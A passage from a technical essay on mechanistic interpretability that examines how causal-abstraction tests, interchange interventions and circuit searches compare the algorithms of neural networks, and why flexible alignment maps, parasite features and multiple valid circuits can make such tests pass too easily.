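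Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood's post, later commented that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. If he is right, comparing two large networks through a shared high-level model will be hard, because researchers won't have a good enough model of either.

### From one network to two

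When researchers have a good high-level causal model H, the natural criterion is that two networks run the same algorithm if both fit H. Each network can have its own alignment map, so the networks may differ in size, layout and how they encode H's variables.

Any two networks with the same outputs share a high-level causal model H, because H can have no variables between input and output. Adding an intermediate variable to H doesn't necessarily distinguish the networks. Network 1 and Network 2 both fit a model that stores the exclusive or of *a* and *b* in an intermediate variable and copies it to the output. We can pair that variable with the whole hidden layer, because replacing the layer's activations with those from another input always gives the answer for that other input.

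More detailed models are more informative, and a network that fits one also fits every coarser version of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the coarsening with bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Dropping the individual comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass. Merging the passes leaves a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, which any correct sorting program fits.

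The relation is not transitive if we require a shared model with at least one real intermediate step but let the model vary from pair to pair. Consider three networks that compute whether an odd number of their four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1. Let *u* be 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, and let *v* be 1 when an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. Each network has only the hidden values listed in the table, and any other inputs it needs feed in directly.

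| Network | Steps | Fits "inputs → *u* → answer" | Fits "inputs → *v* → answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | *u* from *a*, *b*; answer from *u*, *c*, *d* | Yes | No |
| Q | *u* from *a*, *b*; *v* from *u*, *c*; answer from *v*, *d* | Yes | Yes |
| R | *v* from *a*, *b*, *c*; answer from *v*, *d* | No | Yes |

In both models, the answer also depends on the inputs not yet used. P and Q share the model with *u*, because we can ignore *v* in Q. Q and R share the model with *v*, because we can ignore *u* in Q.

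P and R share no model with a real intermediate step. P's only hidden value is *u*, so a shared variable would have to depend only on *u*, and changing *c* could not affect it. R's only hidden value is *v*, so the variable would also have to depend only on *v*, which always changes when *c* does. The variable would therefore be the same for both values of *v*, which means it would never change. All the tests here are exact, so this argument, unlike the argument from gradual change by Blass and colleagues, doesn't depend on small differences or on intuitions about them.

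The result depends on which alignment maps we allow. If P also copied *c* into a hidden unit and used the copy to compute its answer, we could group that unit with *u* and read *v* from the pair. P would then fit the model with *v*, unless we allowed only one hidden unit per variable.

Fixing H and the class of alignment maps in advance makes the relation transitive again. Whether a network fits H then depends only on that network, so if P and Q both fit and Q and R both fit, P and R both fit. Among the networks that fit H, "both fit H" is therefore an equivalence relation, even if we accept any IIA above an agreed cut-off. However, we can then say only that two networks are the same with respect to H under that class of maps. The class matters because unrestricted maps can make the test far too easy, a problem that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines.

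Other researchers have restated these definitions in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines an abstraction as a family of translations between two models that respects how each model's parts fit together, and it places circuit analysis in the same framework. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses a commuting diagram to characterise the abstractions that interchange interventions test. It translates questions about the high-level model into questions about the detailed one, matches up their inputs, and requires the translation to agree with a translation of ordinary interventions. These definitions still relate a network to a particular high-level model, so researchers still have to choose one.

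### Swapping information directly between networks

It is also possible to compare two networks without a detailed H. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation for each network, with an overall scaling factor, so that a chosen number of rotated dimensions hold the information that affects behaviour. He then takes those dimensions from one network, inserts them into the other, and checks whether the second network behaves as the first would have done. In the notation used for DAS, the new state of network 1 is

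h_new = R₁⁻¹((I − D)·R₁·h_base + D·R₂·h_source)

where the base comes from network 1 and the source from network 2. Grant trains both rotations together on swaps in all four directions: from each network to the other and from each network to itself. The swaps within a network help to separate useful information from irrelevant activity. He reports the IIA for the worst direction, so a mapping that works only one way doesn't count as a success.

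Most of the tests use small networks that count. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of response symbols. Grant used both recurrent networks and transformers, which can access all earlier symbols. All the networks had over 99.99% accuracy.

Information transferred well between recurrent networks that differed only in seed, both in the layer that first encodes each symbol and in the hidden state. RSA gave the encoding layer a low score, partly because of the type of correlation Grant used. Hidden states transferred poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though RSA and CKA rated them as fairly similar. The poor transfer reflects a difference in method that the similarity scores didn't detect. As earlier work showed, the transformers recompute the count from the earlier symbols at each step instead of keeping a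 running count, so replacing the state at one step doesn't give them a new count to carry forward.

Grant also compared his method, model alignment search, with model stitching. Stitching worked almost perfectly through a connector with only two dimensions, while model alignment search and DAS needed about four. A stitching connector can use activity that the first network never uses. It also replaces the second network's whole state, so it only has to find one state that works for each answer. Model alignment search has to leave the rest of the state in place, so it is less likely to succeed by accident. Model alignment search also needs only one matrix per network, so comparing ten networks takes ten matrices instead of the 90 that one-way stitching needs.

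Two networks can fit the same simple model and still fail this test. Grant trained other recurrent networks either to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3 or to give its remainder after division by 4. DAS matched each kind of network to a model with a single number variable, but the numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than within one network. All the networks had a number variable, but they encoded it differently. Whether this difference matters depends on whether the encoding is part of the algorithm or only constrains which algorithms are possible, as in Marr's example of decimal and Roman numerals.

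In a test on larger models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on toxic or non-toxic text. Information transferred better among the toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. This suggests the method can detect differences in what models have learned, but it doesn't identify the steps that produce them.

The basic version of the method can also miss a difference in the steps two networks take. In Network 1, the output depends on the hidden layer only through h1 − 2·h2, and in Network 2 only through h1 + h2. If we rotate each hidden layer so that its first dimension carries that network's quantity, and scale the two to match, swapping that dimension always transfers the answer. The IIA would be 100% in all four directions, although the networks fit different algorithms. To distinguish them, we would have to swap something narrower than the answer,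 such as O, which we could choose only because we already had a candidate algorithm in mind.

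## Proofs and counterexamples: when the causal test passes too easily

Whether a network passes the causal test depends on which alignment maps we allow. The maps so far group hidden units or rotate a layer, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps this simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three co-authors allowed any reversible map, meaning one that lets us recover the original activations. They proved that, under five assumptions, a network that solves a task then passes the test for every algorithm that solves that task.

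This theorem undermines the idea that two networks run the same algorithm if both fit the same high-level causal model. If the maps are unrestricted, any two networks that meet the theorem's assumptions fit all the same models, so meeting the criterion shows only that both give the right answers. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle, because it applies even to definitions of implementation that require matching causal structure.

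### The five assumptions

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, which means that we could list them one by one, even if the list never ended.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. Every answer remains possible from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a unit for each variable, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
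5. The network solves the task.

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption, but arbitrary real numbers don't. The second is more doubtful, since a ReLU can merge different inputs. Sutter and his co-authors proved that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden activations. The third assumption can fail in language models because some can never produce certain words, but this seems to be rare.

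The theorem guarantees perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Because it covers only interchange interventions, it doesn't guarantee that the network and the algorithm agree when we set activations to values that no input produces.

### How the proof works

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. In each layer, the map replaces the activations with new coordinates, one for each variable the algorithm needs there, plus at least one spare.

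The first step deals with the states the layer can reach without intervention. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can ensure that no two states share a value in any coordinate. A single coordinate then identifies the whole state. Since different inputs always produce different states, the state determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

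An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs, and many of the resulting combinations match no state that the layer reaches by itself. The map has to turn each combination back into a setting of the activations, and we can choose one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. By the third assumption, some setting makes that answer the clear winner. Every setting close enough to it does the same, because small changes in activations have small effects on the output. There are therefore uncountably many suitable settings, and only countably many are already in use, so we can always choose a free one. The spare coordinate carries the values of earlier variables forward to later layers.

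The alignment map therefore performs the algorithm's computation. For every possible swap, it stores the right answer and a network state that happens to produce it.

### An inert unit changes the verdict

Network 2, with h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a), couldn't fit the model H ("O and not A", where O is "a or b" and A is "a and b"). Its hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which violates the second assumption.

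We can remove this obstacle by adding a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(a), with an outgoing weight of zero. It copies *a* and has no effect on the output. The four inputs now produce four different hidden states, and this network now satisfies all five assumptions. The table gives an alignment map for the extended network, using a simpler version of the proof's construction. The spare coordinate equals *a* whenever the network runs normally.

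| O | A | Spare | Input that produces this combination | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | None | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None | 0, 0, 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | 0, 0, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 0, 0, 5 | 0 |

Only swaps can create the last four combinations. H outputs 0 for all of them, so the map needs four unused hidden states that produce 0. These are easy to find because we can set the inert unit, h3, to 2, 3, 4 or 5 without affecting the output. All 96 interchange interventions now give the answer H predicts, although the network compares its inputs exactly as before.

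### Can training find such maps?

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also reports experiments on the hierarchical equality task. The networks were small, with three hidden layers and over 99% accuracy. Sutter and his co-authors compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the units as they were and searched for the best way to group them. The linear map was the kind used in distributed alignment search (DAS). The non-linear map was a reversible neural network with ten layers.

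The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiment. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, both for the algorithm that computes both pairs' relations and for the one that computes only the first pair's. These variables therefore appeared to be lost in the third layer only because the maps were linear.

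For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training data. They concluded that the map was probably too small for such a complicated function. The network gave different inputs different states, but some of those states were very close together. In the first layer, the closest states with matching relations were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest states with different relations were 0.011 apart.

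The most complex non-linear map also reached an IIA of over 80% on small, untrained networks with random weights. A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, and some of the solution must have come from the map.

The researchers then tested indirect-object identification (IOI) in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Non-linear maps in the middle layer aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters can't do the task, but they aligned with the algorithm too. Their IIA was lower, possibly because the hidden states of small models bunch together in a few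 directions late in training, which makes them harder for a map to separate.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A linear map gave near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

### Linear maps can also pass too easily

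The extended Network 2 passes even when the map must be linear. For all four inputs, O = h2 + h3 and A = h3 − h1. If we use h2 + h3, h3 − h1 and h3 as the new coordinates, the map is linear and invertible, and the output h1 + h2 is always O − A. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, the network gives the right answer for all 96 interventions. Swapping O takes a value that comes partly from h3, which the rest of the network ignores, and uses it to change h2, which the output depends on. If the inert unit is ReLU(10a) instead, a rotation is enough to pass. The same unit made CKA misleadingly high.

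*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar happens in real language models. A parasite feature combines two directions in a layer's activations that are unrelated in the model's own computation. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the steering direction changes the output when we push the activations along it.

They introduce the idea with a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add an inert unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The candidate algorithm is a nonsensical rule that the verb should be singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". The model doesn't follow this rule, but a linear map can make swaps follow it. If *d* is the direction for gender, *s* is the direction for verb number, and the two are perpendicular,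 we can choose a map for which a swap gives

h_new = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) (d + λs)

where λ is a number that we choose. The swap reads the difference in gender and writes λ times that difference into verb number. For example, let "the man next to the counter" have the values −1 for gender and −1 for verb number, where a positive number value leads to "are". The same phrase with "woman" has the values +1 and −1. If the man is the base, the woman is the source and λ is 1, the difference in gender is 2. Adding 2 to both values gives +1 and +1, so the model continues with "are".

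A suitable λ exists if the groups are compact and far enough apart. Let one group lie above δ along *d* and the other below −δ, so that a swap between groups always reads a difference of more than 2δ. Let *t* be the distance along *s* at which the output changes reliably, and let *M* be the furthest that any ordinary state lies along *s*. A swap between groups has the intended effect if 2δλ is at least *M* + *t*. A swap within a group should leave the answer alone. This holds if λ*w* is less than *g*, where *w* is the group's greatest width along *d* and *g* is the smallest distance from any ordinary state to the steering threshold. Both conditions can hold whenever

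(M + t) / 2δ < g / w

This condition doesn't depend on what the two directions mean. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

### Gender, verbs and carried digits

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole layer and then apply any reversible linear map to just two of the new coordinates.

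The first experiment tested the gender rule on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, using only singular subjects and no added inert unit. The learned maps made swaps follow the rule strongly in many layers, while pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. We could still reject this rule from the model's ordinary answers alone, since the model never writes "the woman are".

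The second experiment is more worrying, because the candidate algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The candidate, taken from a common benchmark for interpretability methods, adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and adjusts the tens digit accordingly. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but searches using the more flexible maps found a direction that produced the predicted changes.

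Sutter and colleagues then gave three reasons to think that the model wasn't using this direction to carry:

- Along one direction in the two-dimensional space they had found, sums with a carry separated from sums without one. A perpendicular direction controlled the change in the answer, and all the ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change. For true agreement between subjects and verbs, by contrast, each prompt already lay in the region for its own answer.
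- Removing the whole two-dimensional space reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. Removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13.
- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy in every case. No sensible method of addition works like this.

The third result seems the most persuasive because it shows that the test would have passed for nine algorithms that the model almost certainly doesn't use. The ablation result is weaker because the drop, though small, is larger than for most random spaces, and Sutter and colleagues point out that other components can compensate for a removed one. They also accept that the model may compute a genuine carry elsewhere or encode it non-linearly.

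### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Sutter and colleagues relate parasite features to an earlier dispute. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that later layers don't use with a dormant direction, which doesn't vary between inputs but would change the output if activated. Makelov and colleagues considered such swaps unfaithful because they rely on the model's null space, the directions that have no effect on its output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in the null space, so using the null space isn't a fault in itself.

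Two small cases show why both sides were partly right. In the first, a network stores a variable *v* in two units, so that its state is (*v*, *v*), but later layers read only the first unit. The direction that mixes the units equally lies partly in the null space. Swapping along it turns the base's state into the source's state, which the network reaches in normal operation. In the second case, the first unit stores *v* but nothing reads it, while the second unit is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. If the source's *v* is larger by 2, a swap along the same mixed direction adds 1 to both units. This makes the second unit active, which never happens in normal operation, and changes the output.

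This suggests checking whether a swap produces states that the network never normally reaches, but such a check can miss parasite features. Their steering direction may be active in ordinary use, as verb number is, so a swap can produce a state that the network normally reaches, but on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat Makelov's illusions as a special case. On their account, a parasite feature is unfaithful because its two directions are causally unrelated. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define in a neural network, and they offer sufficient conditions for it rather than necessary ones.

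### Does it matter what the network represents?

Geiger and colleagues count even alignments with unrestricted maps as implementation in a minimal sense, because with the map we know exactly how to control the network as though it ran the algorithm. They add that these maps were strikingly hard to learn. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the other two algorithms aligned almost perfectly.

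They also discuss whether an account of representation could exclude the bad cases. On the account they use, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses this information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The unit h3 in the extended Network 2 fails the second requirement because the network never uses the information h3 carries about *a*. The variable O = h2 + h3 is harder to exclude because changing it affects the output just as H predicts, and O meets the second requirement if that effect counts as use.

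Geiger and colleagues take the content of an internal variable to depend largely on its causal role, so they recognise that loose maps allow too many claims about representation. They suggest that an independent theory of content might rule some of these claims out, but it would have to rely on something besides the effects of interventions. One option is to ask what the network uses when nobody intervenes. Removing h3 leaves every output of the extended Network 2 unchanged, but without it we can no longer tell O and A apart for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is good evidence that the alignment depended on something the network doesn't use.

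### Restricting the map

If we allow only groups of whole units, the extended Network 2 fails the test for H, as it should. Determining O requires both h2 and h3, and determining A requires both h1 and h3, but h3 can't belong to both groups. But the same restriction gave the wrong verdict on the hierarchical equality network. Allowing rotations isn't right for every network either, because a rotation can also align H with the version of Network 2 that contains ReLU(10a).

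Sutter and his co-authors faced the same difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance on IOI more closely than non-linear ones did, so they leaned towards the linear results, but they couldn't formally justify this preference. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

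The problem also arises with probes, small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the variable for itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers have tried penalising complicated probes, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and checking how well a probe can memorise meaningless labels, but they haven't agreed on a solution.

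Restricting maps to linear ones also has a drawback if networks store some variables non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives the example of language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues describe such findings as linear features that need more than one dimension. They knew of no variable with a demonstrated causal role that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

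### Testing on new inputs

The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, so we might expect it to fail on new inputs. In one IOI experiment, the non-linear map had a low IIA on the test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable.

This kind of test fits Geiger and colleagues' view that an explanation should help with prediction. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers should still be able to do so when the currency changes.

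The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained often did well on unseen examples of the same kind as the training examples. Parasite features can also pass a harder test. In another experiment, they gave sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" to Llama 3.1 and trained a map to make the topic control the model's sentiment label. Entertainment was supposed to lead to "positive" and food to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, but swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map transferred to new words because the model already had general directions for topic and sentiment.

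Whatever map is used, a causal test can also fail to distinguish two variables if they always vary together in the inputs. If all the masculine subjects in a test are singular and all the feminine ones plural, swapping number gives the same results as swapping gender. To tell them apart, we need sentences in which one changes and the other doesn't.

### Controls

Another precaution is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the IIA is just as high, the score is due to the map rather than to anything the network learned. This control would have revealed the problem with the non-linear maps for IOI, which aligned perfectly with untrained models. It is less likely to reveal a parasite feature, because training may create the discriminative and steering directions that the feature combines. A map could then fail on the random network and pass on the trained one, even though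 the trained network doesn't run the algorithm.

For parasite features, a better control is to keep the trained network and change the algorithm. If the search also succeeds for a rule the network clearly doesn't follow, such as a carry that adds 7, then its success with a sensible rule is weak evidence that the network follows that rule. This control works only if the nonsensical rule is about as easy to align as the sensible one, which researchers have to judge for each task.

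When we compare two networks, we need to run this control on both. Sutter and colleagues also found maps from gender to verb number in other language models. If we judged by those swaps alone, we would wrongly conclude that the models choose verbs with the same gender-based algorithm, when none of them uses it for that.

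## Exhaustive search in tiny networks: how many algorithms fit one network?

Even when a candidate algorithm passes every control, other algorithms might pass too, and nobody can try them all on a large network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks so small that a computer could check every circuit and a full list of candidate algorithms. They asked whether explanations of these networks are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation passes the tests.

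The networks were multilayer perceptrons, like Networks 1 and 2, and they learned Boolean functions such as exclusive or. Each explanation consisted of a set of logic gates that computes the function and a location in the network for each gate.

### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues divide existing methods into two strategies. In the one they call "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit within the network that reproduces the network's answers on its own, then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. To pass, the circuit must make no errors and the interpretation must be consistent, meaning that the neurons' activations match the values of the gates it assigns to them on every input.

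In "what-then-where", researchers start from a formula, search the network for places that could hold the formula's intermediate values, and test each placement with interchange interventions. A placement passes only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1.

A single circuit can have several consistent interpretations. In Network 1, the hidden unit h1 has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we call 0 "false" and anything higher "true", h1 is an "or" gate. If we swap the labels, it is a "nor" gate. Similarly, h2 can be "and" or "not and". The output gate also has two possible interpretations. When h1 is "or" and h2 is "and", h2 is never true while h1 is false, so "h1 and not h2" and "exactly one of h1 and h2" both give the right answer on all four inputs. With one cut-off per unit and two choices for each of the three gates, Network 1 has eight consistent interpretations.

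Interchange interventions remove some of this ambiguity. A swap can make h1 false and h2 true, and Network 1 then outputs 0. The rule "exactly one of h1 and h2" predicts 1, so the rule fails.

### The counts

In their main example, a network trained on exclusive or, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with no errors. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one network. When they started from formulas instead, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1. A second example network had 59 circuits with no errors and 114,230 interpretations. For that network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed the causal test.

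The number of interpretations depends on which differences we count, so it is hard to take at face value. Exchanging "or" for "nor" in Network 1 only changes which state of a unit we call true, and few people would call the result a new algorithm. The four formulas are more worrying, because the causal test was strict enough to reject the other 52 but still accepted all four.

Larger networks had far more valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues still found more than one when they trained for longer, added noise or trained one network on several functions at once. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for the causes in similar small networks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced the networks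 to one causal pathway but with increasingly redundant circuits, so a network can have many valid circuits without having many algorithms.

### A network that fits two algorithms

We can build a network that passes the causal test for two different algorithms by combining Networks 1 and 2. Network 3 has four hidden units. The units h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) come from Network 1, and g1 = ReLU(a − b) and g2 = ReLU(b − a) come from Network 2. The output is h1 − 2·h2 + 2·g1 + 2·g2, and anything above 1.5 counts as 1. The four inputs give 0, 3, 3 and 0, so the network computes exclusive or.

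To test "*a* or *b*, and not both", we assign h1, g1 and g2 to O ("*a* or *b*") and h2 to A ("*a* and *b*"). To test "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*", we assign g1 to P ("*a* and not *b*") and g2 to Q ("*b* and not *a*"), and ignore h1 and h2. The table covers every combination that swaps can produce.

| Algorithm | Values after the swap | Network 3: output | Network 3: answer | Algorithm: answer |
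|---|---|---|---|---|
| O and not A | O = 0, A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O and not A | O = 1, A = 0 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| O and not A | O = 0, A = 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| O and not A | O = 1, A = 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P or Q | Both 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P or Q | One is 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| P or Q | Both 1 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both algorithms have an IIA of 1, and neither is a coarser version of the other. Both alignment maps use groups of whole units, so the result doesn't depend on the flexible maps behind the triviality theorem.

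This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. Suppose one researcher tests "O and not A" on Networks 1 and 3, finds that both pass, and reports that they share an algorithm. A colleague tests "P or Q", finds that only Network 3 passes, and reports that the two networks' algorithms differ. Neither has made a mistake in testing. If each researcher stops at the first algorithm that passes, they could study two identical copies of Network 3 and conclude that the copies work differently. Finding different algorithms in two networks is therefore weak evidence of a difference until someone has tested each algorithm on the other network.

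### From a few neurons to language models

These results may not carry over to large networks. Exclusive or has only four inputs, so many algorithms can fit the same network. A realistic task has many more inputs, which could rule out some of those algorithms. But a larger network also has more places where an algorithm could be implemented, which could increase the number that fit.

Language models are too large to search exhaustively. The GPT-2 graph that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has about 32,500 edges, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 10,000 digits. They instead ran an automatic search repeatedly, with a penalty for reusing edges. For indirect-object identification (IOI), they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that always ranked the right name above the wrong one, even with every other edge set to zero. The circuits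 shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either.

After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a unique mechanism, but those 11 edges alone performed the task with over 90% accuracy. Three of them alone reached 86.7%, and removing these three from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. The circuits may therefore have had more in common than their overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues reply that the three edges aren't essential, since they found accurate circuits without them when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

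Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a random series of words, later sees the start of the series again, and must supply the next word. The researchers extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequency, and the circuits for rare words were consistently larger. But edges that the search selected only for rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that activations from one group could substitute for those from another.

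A test that never finds differences would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Their tests detected that these two rules used different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so the frequency groups could still differ at a finer level.

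*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) searches exhaustively in language models of one to two billion parameters by considering only 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France" in the example. Replacing the full group had this effect on 28 questions, counted across three models. For 17 of them, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to produce it.

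Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative. It suggests that such pairs may exist simply because many small pushes can change the model's answer when it is nearly undecided, and each push need not be a separate algorithm.

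### Unstable searches

When an automatic search returns a different circuit on a second run, the network may have several valid circuits (non-identifiability), or the search may be noisy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data, from instability in the estimate, which better methods might reduce. They used a fast approximate search to measure this instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters.

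They drew 100 new samples from each dataset and repeated the search on each sample. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. The figure was 80% when they paraphrased the prompts instead. The method's settings mattered even more. In one task, when they changed how the search combined scores and what it substituted for the original activations, the resulting circuit overlapped with the typical one by less than 9%. Even when they measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, it varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean, so approximation wasn't the only cause of the variation.

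They tentatively suggest an average overlap above 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits (2026)* aims to guarantee that a circuit won't change when the dataset changes within set limits. Neither would show that a circuit is unique, because a search can return the same circuit every time and still miss others.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a network. In Network 3, for example, setting either Q or O to 0 changes the answer for (0, 1) from 1 to 0. Each algorithm correctly predicts the effect of its own intervention, so we could use either for control. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy (2025)* goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition. It argues for judging decompositions by how well they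 support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

On this view, Network 3 has two correct descriptions. That is reasonable for a single network, but it means that "the algorithm of Network 3" doesn't refer to anything definite, so a comparison that relies on this phrase has no definite answer. Méloux and colleagues think non-uniqueness is a problem if we expect an explanation to provide understanding. They also allow that it may be unavoidable, since some sciences have several valid theories of the same thing.

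Another reply is to make the tests stricter by requiring an algorithm's units to work without the rest of the network. In Network 3, g1 and g2 still give the right output for every input if we remove h1 and h2, but h1 and h2 always give 0 if we remove g1 and g2. This favours "P or Q". But if we lower the weights on g1 and g2 from 2 to 1 and the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, each pair works without the other. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help either, because the two pairs have the same number of units and connections.

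Results from GPT-2 suggest that stricter tests make the circuits that pass more alike, but still allow more than one. Chen and colleagues compared two goals for an automatic circuit search on the IOI task. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. Some of the variety under the first goal therefore arose because that goal ignored most of the model's output.

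A third proposal is to require agreement across several kinds of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)*, a later paper from the same group as the exhaustive search, adds that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives and report their uncertainty. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. However, requiring more tests may rule out every explanation instead of leaving exactly one. Makou and colleagues point out that many published circuits already fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

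We can compare networks without finding a unique algorithm for each one. We fix a list of candidate algorithms and a class of alignment maps, then test every candidate on every network. Two networks count as the same, relative to that list, if the same candidates pass on both. With our two candidates and maps that use groups of whole units, only "O and not A" passes on Network 1, only "P or Q" passes on Network 2, and both pass on Network 3, so all three networks differ. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm a researcher tries first. For tiny networks, the list can include every formula up to a chosen size, but for a language model it can include only the algorithms people have thought to test.

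## Networks with a known, built-in algorithm

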